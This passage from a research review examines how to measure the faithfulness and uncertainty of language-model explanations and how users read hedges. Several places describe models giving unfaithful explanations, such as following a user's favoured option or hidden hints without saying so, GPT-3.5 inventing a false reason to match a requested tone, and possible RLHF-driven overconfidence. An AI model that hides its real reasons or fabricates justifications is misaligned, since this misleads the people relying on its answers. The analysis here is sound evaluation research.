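The published formula also counts unpaired steps only in the first of the two graphs, so comparing run 2 with run 1, in that order, would give a distance of 0.15 instead of 1.55. The formula compares only the texts of the nodes and links, not which nodes each link connects. Rearranging the same steps and sub-questions would therefore give a distance of zero, even though the method is meant to capture the structure of the reasoning.

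Variance is also a strange choice for the score because it can rise when the explanations agree more. Suppose three runs give three different explanations, each at a distance of 0.9 from the other two. The distances are equal, so their variance is zero. If two of the explanations were identical, the distances would be 0, 0.9 and 0.9, with a variance of 0.18. Including each graph's zero distance to itself, as the notation suggests, changes the two scores to 0.18 and 0.20, so the second is still higher. The average distance would avoid this problem.

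The graph also comes from separate prompts, so it may not match the reasoning the model would have written by itself. In *GUT*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier graph methods for relying heavily on such self-prompting. They instead sample ordinary reasoning chains and use a small entailment model to merge equivalent steps into one graph. They report that their score separates right answers from wrong ones better than 45 other uncertainty scores, but this doesn't show whether it can identify unfaithful explanations.

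### Whether the spread tracks faithfulness

Da and colleagues also measured faithfulness by early answering. For an explanation with *n* steps, the score is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{the answer after } k \text{ steps equals the final answer}\bigr].$$

If a model reaches "winter" only after the third of four steps, two of the four answers match the final one and *F* is 0.5. A useful uncertainty score should correlate negatively with *F*, because uncertain explanations should be less faithful. The table gives the graph method's correlations, followed by the most negative correlation among four simpler methods that compare the explanations as text. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions.

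| Model | BoolQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.03, −0.12 | −0.35, −0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | −0.29, −0.22 | −0.22, −0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | −0.14, −0.04 | −0.43, −0.13 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | −0.24, −0.08 | −0.14, −0.08 |
| Phi-4 | 0.01, −0.09 | 0.12, −0.14 |

The graph method performs best in 6 of the 10 comparisons, which doesn't support Da and colleagues' claim that it consistently outperforms the others. Its strongest correlation, −0.43, accounts for about 18% of the variation in faithfulness. They recommend the method for models that follow instructions well, because Phi-4 and the small Llama model often failed to produce a valid graph.

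Some of the simpler methods had large correlations in the wrong direction. With the DeepSeek model, one reached 0.68 on GSM8K and two reached 0.56 on BoolQ, so explanations that varied more scored as more faithful. Question difficulty could explain this. On an easy question, a model gives much the same explanation every time. It also reaches its answer after one step, so early answering gives the explanation a low faithfulness score. Harder questions produce more varied explanations with higher scores.

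Another flaw of early answering is that the highest score an explanation can get depends on its number of steps, *n*. The full explanation nearly always leads to the final answer, so *F* can hardly exceed 1 − 1/*n*. A two-step explanation can score at most about 0.5, and a ten-step explanation about 0.9, regardless of how faithful they are.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Agreement between explanations comes with no guarantee, but conformal prediction provides one for sets of possible answers. It requires *n* questions with known answers and a score for how poorly an answer fits the model's predictions. A program computes the score of the right answer to each question. The threshold is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these scores, where α is the acceptable error rate. For a new question, the set contains every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

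With 99 questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. The set therefore contains the right answer with a probability of 90%. In general, as *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) states the result,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

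The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores produce large sets. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new question and the old ones were equally likely to come in any order. A change in the kind of question users ask can break this condition.

### A guarantee for important words

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Li and Huai, 2025) adapts this idea to explanations that consist of important words. The model gives each word in a medical question an importance score from 0 to 1. The explanation set contains every word with a score of at least 1 − λ, so a larger λ includes more words.

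Choosing λ requires questions for which people have marked the essential words. For each question, the program calculates the share of the marked words that the set misses. It then chooses the smallest λ for which the average share across the *n* questions is at most

$$\alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{n}.$$

With 100 questions and α = 0.2, the limit is 0.192, slightly below 0.2 to allow for the possibility that the set misses every marked word in the new question. Li and Huai prove that the expected share of marked words the set misses in that question is then at most α.

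Coverage of 1 − α therefore means that the set contains at least that share of the marked words on average, not that the whole explanation is right with probability 1 − α. The tests used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with α set to 0.45 and 0.8, which guarantees only 55% and 20% of the marked words on average. At α = 0.45, Gemini's sets missed 44% of the marked words on one benchmark and averaged about three words on another.

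The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of irrelevant words, since a set containing the entire question would meet it. If the importance scores were random, the program could still reach 55% coverage by including about 55% of all words. Set size is therefore a better indication than coverage of whether the scores are informative. For a question about a knee injury, the set had six words, and annotators had marked four of them: "lateral", "knee", "tackled" and "twisting".

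An average can also hide bad cases. An average miss rate of 45% could come from missing 10% of the marked words in half the questions and 80% in the rest. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary conformal prediction, where easy prompts can get more coverage than the target level and hard ones less. An exact guarantee for each prompt is impossible without strong assumptions.

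Typing errors and unusual wording can break exchangeability. To handle this, Li and Huai replace a few words with synonyms and use each word's highest score across the variants. On noisy questions, this kept the missing share within the limit, which the ordinary version often exceeded, but it made the sets slightly larger.

The main limitation is that the words treated as the true explanation may not be the ones that influenced the model. Annotators read a reference explanation of the right answer and marked the words in the question that seemed essential to it, so the marked words show why the answer is right. If a model chose its answer only because of the word "tackled", a set containing all the marked words would have perfect coverage but would misrepresent the model's reasons.

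Conformal prediction can also filter the steps of an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that keeps a step only if it also keeps the earlier steps that support it. On mathematics problems, the method kept at least 80% of the original claims while 90% of the filtered arguments were correct and properly supported. But even if an argument is valid, the model may have found its answer another way, so this guarantee doesn't cover faithfulness either.

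### Stable explanations that don't drive the answer

Consistency across repeated explanations can't show that they are faithful, a property that *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines in causal terms. A model might always choose the option a user seems to favor and always justify it with the same medical argument. Its explanations would agree, but none would mention that the user's apparent preference caused the choice.

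In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) measured stability and faithfulness separately. To measure stability, they had six models answer 150 medical exam questions ten times each and list the clinical concepts behind their answers. To measure faithfulness, they removed each of five cited concepts from the question in turn and checked whether the answer changed. In the table, "same concepts" is the share of all concepts cited in either of two runs that were cited in both.

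| Model | Same answer | Similarity of reasoning text | Same concepts | Cited concepts whose removal changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 25% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 13% |
| MedGemma (27B) | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 23% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM (8B) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 33% |

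Bolla and colleagues report that 23.3% of the cited concepts affected the answer overall, although the figures for the six models average 25%. MiniMax wrote much more consistent explanations than DeepSeek, but removing the concepts MiniMax cited changed its answer less than half as often as it did for DeepSeek.

They also found that the more consistently a model answered a question, the fewer of its cited concepts affected the answer, with a correlation of −0.466. Part of this correlation could be due to chance. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, two runs of the same question will give different answers 42% of the time. If the researchers sampled the answers to the altered questions in the same way, the test would count many of these random changes as effects of removing the concept. The contrast between MiniMax and DeepSeek avoids this problem because the two models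 were about equally consistent in their answers.

There are two other reasons for caution. A concept can influence an answer even if removing it changes nothing, because another clue in the question may be enough. The explanations were also stable mainly in their general wording, while the concepts they listed overlapped very little, and MiniMax's overlapped less than DeepSeek's. The study is therefore good evidence that similar-sounding explanations can be unfaithful, but it didn't test explanations that cite the same concepts every time.

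Uncertainty may still reveal some kinds of unfaithfulness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) tests whether each reasoning step depends on the earlier steps it should logically build on. It found that uncertainty about the answer was higher when the answer step failed this test, with rank correlations from 0.330 to 0.796, but had no clear relation to unfaithfulness across the whole chain of reasoning.

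Explanations that vary between samples aren't necessarily unfaithful, because each may give only some of the model's reasons. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports tests in which a question contained a hint and the model changed its answer to match. When the hint came from a professor, sampling 16 explanations instead of one made it much more likely that at least one was faithful about the hint, raising the rate to close to 0.9 for a small Gemma model. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in black squares or metadata, so it is harder to regard the explanations that omitted those hints as merely incomplete.

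## What users conclude from hedges and explanations

Most users decide whether to believe an answer by reading it once, with any hedges and reasons it includes, and never see repeated samples or hidden states. In experiments, people tend to believe assistants too readily, though a few words of doubt can make them more careful.

### People's confidence compared with the model's

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether readers can judge from an assistant's explanation how likely its answer is to be right (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

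The participants didn't see the model's own confidence, which the researchers took from the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D on MMLU questions and from P(True) on TriviaQA questions. The table compares the model's confidence with the participants' confidence in the same answers.

| Model and questions | ECE: model, people | AUROC: model, people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 0.104, 0.264 | 0.751, 0.589 |
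| PaLM 2, MMLU | 0.154, 0.291 | 0.746, 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, TriviaQA | 0.141, 0.165 | 0.781, 0.593 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) the calibration gap and the difference in AUROC the discrimination gap. The discrimination gap is large for all three models. People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the models' probabilities contained much more information.

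The calibration gap is less consistent. It is small for GPT-4o mini, and the choice of questions may explain some of it. The researchers selected questions to cover the full range of model confidence, which made the trivia set unusually hard. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so a participant who expected its usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. Question selection can't explain the result for PaLM 2, whose accuracy was about 50% on both the selected questions and the full benchmark.

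All three models date from before 2025, so the gaps may be different for current assistants.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, 179 other people saw responses in which the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34.

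People's confidence rose with each increase in the certainty expressed and in the length of the explanation. But longer explanations didn't help them recognise errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of certainty, and the statistical test favored no difference by about four to one. Readers seem to have treated length as a sign of reliability.

Steyvers and colleagues then filtered the existing ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations only when the model's confidence was at most 0.65, and ratings of "sure" explanations only when it was above 0.75.

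| Model | People's ECE: default, matched | People's AUROC: default, matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264, 0.150 | 0.589, 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291, 0.225 | 0.602, 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165, 0.111 | 0.593, 0.689 |

Matched wording narrowed both gaps, and another experiment with 81 people and less formulaic hedges gave similar results. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on these same ratings. Across all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the ECE averaged 0.203 and the AUROC 0.649, which are improvements a little over half as large as those in the table.

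A hedge can convey the right level of confidence even when the explanation attached to it is wrong. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When prompted to explain why it was unsure, it made up a reason to fit the requested tone, writing that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

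Steyvers and colleagues suggest two causes for the overconfident default explanations. First, RLHF may train models to match people's preference for detailed, convincing answers, which fits the earlier finding that reward models favor high stated confidence. Second, a model may produce text that supports an answer it has already given. The experiment's prompt may have strengthened the second effect, since it gave the model its answer and asked for an explanation.

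### Hedges in the first person

The people in that study had to judge the answers without looking anything up, whereas Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, let participants use any source. They recruited 404 people online to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions and gave most of the participants a fictional AI search engine to help. Its answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

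One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and in a general form for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). A fourth group had no AI system. The last column shows how much participants wanted to use the system, rated from 1 to 5.

| Group | Same answer as the system | Correct answers | Wish to use it |
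|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI system | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. General hedges didn't change either significantly. Kim and colleagues conclude that grammatical person matters, but the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, only in their wish to use the system. Comparing answers within each group, the general hedge lowered agreement more, from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones, while the first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%.

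Much of the gain in accuracy also seems to come from greater caution overall. In the first-person group, people got 73.6% of the questions right when the system's answer had no hedge and 75.7% when it had one, compared with 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges.

Whether a hedge is in the first person may also affect what people think caused the uncertainty. About 21% of people who saw first-person hedges blamed the system's own limits, compared with 7% of those who saw general hedges. The second group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. The researchers had added the hedges at random, so none of these explanations was true.

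An exploratory analysis shows why the placement of hedges matters. Each cell gives people's accuracy without and with a hedge on the answer.

| Hedge | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2%, 89.2% | 43.6%, 52.0% |
| General | 94.8%, 83.1% | 32.8%, 48.0% |

A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the system was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the system was wrong. If people always reacted this way, adding the hedge would improve their accuracy only on answers with less than a 74% chance of being right, because 8.4 / (3.0 + 8.4) = 0.74. For the general hedge, the threshold is 57%. These are rough figures from one experiment, but they show that hedging every answer would make people less accurate if the assistant was usually right.

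### Whether the words match the model's confidence

To place hedges well, an assistant has to use them when it is in fact unsure. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measure this by comparing two numbers for each claim in an answer. The decisiveness *d* is the probability a reader would give the claim from its wording alone, as estimated by a language model. The confidence *c* is the share of 20 newly sampled answers that don't contradict the claim. For an answer with *n* claims, the score is

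$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - c_i|.$$

Suppose an assistant writes "Saskatoon is the capital of Saskatchewan", and a reader would take this as 95% certain, but 8 of 20 new samples name another city. The model's confidence is 0.6, which is 0.35 lower than the wording conveys, so the score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. If all 20 samples named Saskatoon, the score would be 0.95, although the answer is wrong. The score measures how closely the wording matches the model's confidence, not whether that confidence is justified.

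A model that is nearly always confident gets a high average score by never hedging. To correct for this, Yona and colleagues sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and give every bin equal weight. They tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, no model hedged, and the corrected scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Asking the models to hedge when uncertain produced some hedges, but the hedges were only weakly related to confidence. The best score was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra.

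Later work found similar results. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports that asking models to express uncertainty brings only modest gains, and that they still sound more confident than their sampled answers justify. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

Both Yona and colleagues and the 2026 paper treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording has nothing to do with its confidence. This is true of a model that always sounds certain, but not of every such model. If every answer has the same decisiveness *d* and confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average score is

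$$1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}.$$

The score is 0.5 for *d* = 1, 0.66 for *d* = 0.8, and 0.75 for *d* = 0.5. An assistant that attached the same "it could be" to every answer would therefore beat every model in the 2024 test, even though its hedges would not help users decide which answers to doubt. A score of 0.7 is evidence of honest hedging only when accompanied by a correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

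### Rewriting answers with calibrated hedges

Instead of relying on the assistant to choose its own hedges, a second program can add them afterwards. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, propose a method that works in four steps:

1. The program estimates confidence in the answer from its wording, from token probabilities, or from agreement among 20 samples.
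2. It corrects this number with a formula fitted on questions with known answers.
3. It looks up hedges that readers associate with the corrected number.
4. A language model rewrites the answer using those hedges.

The formula in step 2 is called Platt scaling. It turns an average confidence μ into

$$\mu' = \sigma\!\left(w \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + b\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function and *w* and *b* are the fitted numbers. With *w* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.5, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.73. The rewritten answer might then say that the capital is "probably" Saskatoon.

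For step 3, Yeh and colleagues built a dictionary of hedges. They had three language models rate how confident each hedge sounds in various sentences, then recorded each hedge's average rating and how much its ratings varied. The program first finds the 30 hedges whose averages are closest to the target, then keeps the five whose whole spread of ratings fits best.

They tested the method on five models' answers to questions from MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 (a reading comprehension benchmark) and TruthfulQA. The models had about 7 to 31 billion parameters. The table shows how much the rewriting lowered the ECE of the confidence that the answers conveyed, when the formula came from the same benchmark.

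| Source of the confidence | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the answer | 38% | 43% | 40% |
| Token probabilities | 47% | 51% | 42% |
| Agreement among samples | 50% | 59% | 45% |

Agreement among samples also worked best overall when the formula came from a different benchmark, with reductions of 30% to 62%. The method did better than asking a model to hedge. It also did better than giving the rewriting model the target confidence without suggesting hedges, so the dictionary helps.

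If the program takes its confidence from the wording of the answer, Platt scaling with a positive *w* can make the tone more cautious. Like temperature scaling of a yes-or-no score, though, it adds no information about which answers deserve the most caution. Agreement among samples can supply that information, but it requires generating 20 answers.

Yeh and colleagues also report improvements on their own measure, Faithfulness Divergence, which penalises an answer more when readers agree on a confidence that turns out to be misplaced. But the measure rewards wording that sounds less sure than the evidence justifies, so the ECE results are the better guide. When readers agree closely, the penalty is about (1 − μ)/(2μ) for a right answer and μ/(2(1 − μ)) for a wrong one, where μ is the average confidence they perceive. For answers that are right 90% of the time, the average penalty is therefore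 0.50 for wording that conveys 90% confidence and 0.30 for wording that conveys 75%.

The main weakness is that no people read the rewritten answers. The three models that rated the hedges in the dictionary also judged the results, so the method may have learned those models' interpretations of hedges. The researchers compared the models' ratings with people's ratings of hedged answers from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). That comparison supports the ratings, but an experiment like that of Steyvers and colleagues would show whether the rewriting helps people.

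### What "likely" means, and whether to use numbers

Readers disagree about what hedges mean, which is a problem for any dictionary of hedges. Suppose an assistant calls answers "likely" when they have a 70% chance of being right. If half its readers take the word to mean 50% and the other half 90%, their average is right even though every reader is 20 points off. Steyvers and colleagues computed people's ECE for whole groups, so it could hide errors of this kind. They also found only moderate agreement between participants about the nine explanation styles, with average correlations of 0.34 to 0.55.

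Yeh and colleagues represent a hedge by a spread of probabilities because readers interpret the same hedge differently. Readers might take each of two hedges to mean 75% on average, but their estimates might typically fall within 7 points of that average for one hedge and within 19 for the other. The hedge with the narrower spread is usually the better choice because more readers will understand it as intended.

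Small changes in wording may matter too. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's", 88% after "I'm sure it's" and 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". All the percentages listed in the paper are multiples of 4, which would fit 25 judgements per phrase. If so, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is only four judgements and could easily be chance, while the difference between "sure" and "not sure" is far too large for that.

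The argument for numbers is that they avoid this ambiguity. "70%" is the same claim for every reader, and anyone with a record of outcomes can check it. But Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people, including experts, often misread numerical and graphical displays of uncertainty. Sun and colleagues add that a figure such as 73% is hard to put in context.

Words are easier than numbers to fit into a conversation, and people often prefer them. Yona and colleagues note that words can also convey where the doubt comes from, which a percentage can't. Neither Steyvers and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues compared words with numbers, so their results don't show which works better. A display could give both, for example "probably Saskatoon (about 70%)", which would fix the meaning of "probably" and leave room for a reason. An experiment would be needed to find out whether users read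 it correctly.

### Trust or better decisions

Developers could judge a confidence display by how much users trust the assistant or by how good users' decisions are. These two measures can give opposite results. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people most wanted to use the system when it gave general hedges and least wanted to when it gave first-person hedges, but they answered more questions correctly with the first-person hedges.

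People's own sense of understanding is not a reliable measure either. The group that saw no hedges agreed, with an average rating of 4 out of 5, that they understood what the answers were based on and when they might be wrong. But when the system was wrong, this group got only 33% of the questions right, compared with 65% for people who had no AI system. Ratings of explanations have the same limitation. People ranked CLUE's explanations on qualities such as helpfulness, not on whether the explanations led to better verdicts.

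Users don't benefit from an accurate assistant if they don't trust it enough to use it. How much trust is appropriate depends on how often the assistant is right. Low trust was reasonable in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where half of the system's answers were wrong, but the same hedges from a system that was right 95% of the time could lead people to ignore good advice.

Decision quality has its own drawback, because it depends on what else the user can do. Matched wording helped Steyvers and colleagues' participants recognise doubtful answers but didn't make their own answers more accurate. They knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model, and when they rejected its answer, they were right only 33% of the time. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, and those who saw first-person hedges reported doing so for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

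A simple calculation shows what accurate confidence is worth to someone who can check. If checking costs *k*, always gives the right answer, and a mistake costs *L*, a user should check an answer with probability *p* of being right whenever

$$(1-p)\,L > k.$$

If checking an answer takes two minutes and a mistake wastes twenty, checking saves time on average whenever the answer is less than 90% likely to be right. A user who reads a fluent explanation and thinks an answer is 95% likely to be right, when the real figure is 70%, expects to lose one minute by accepting it and so doesn't check. The real expected loss is six minutes, three times as long as checking takes.
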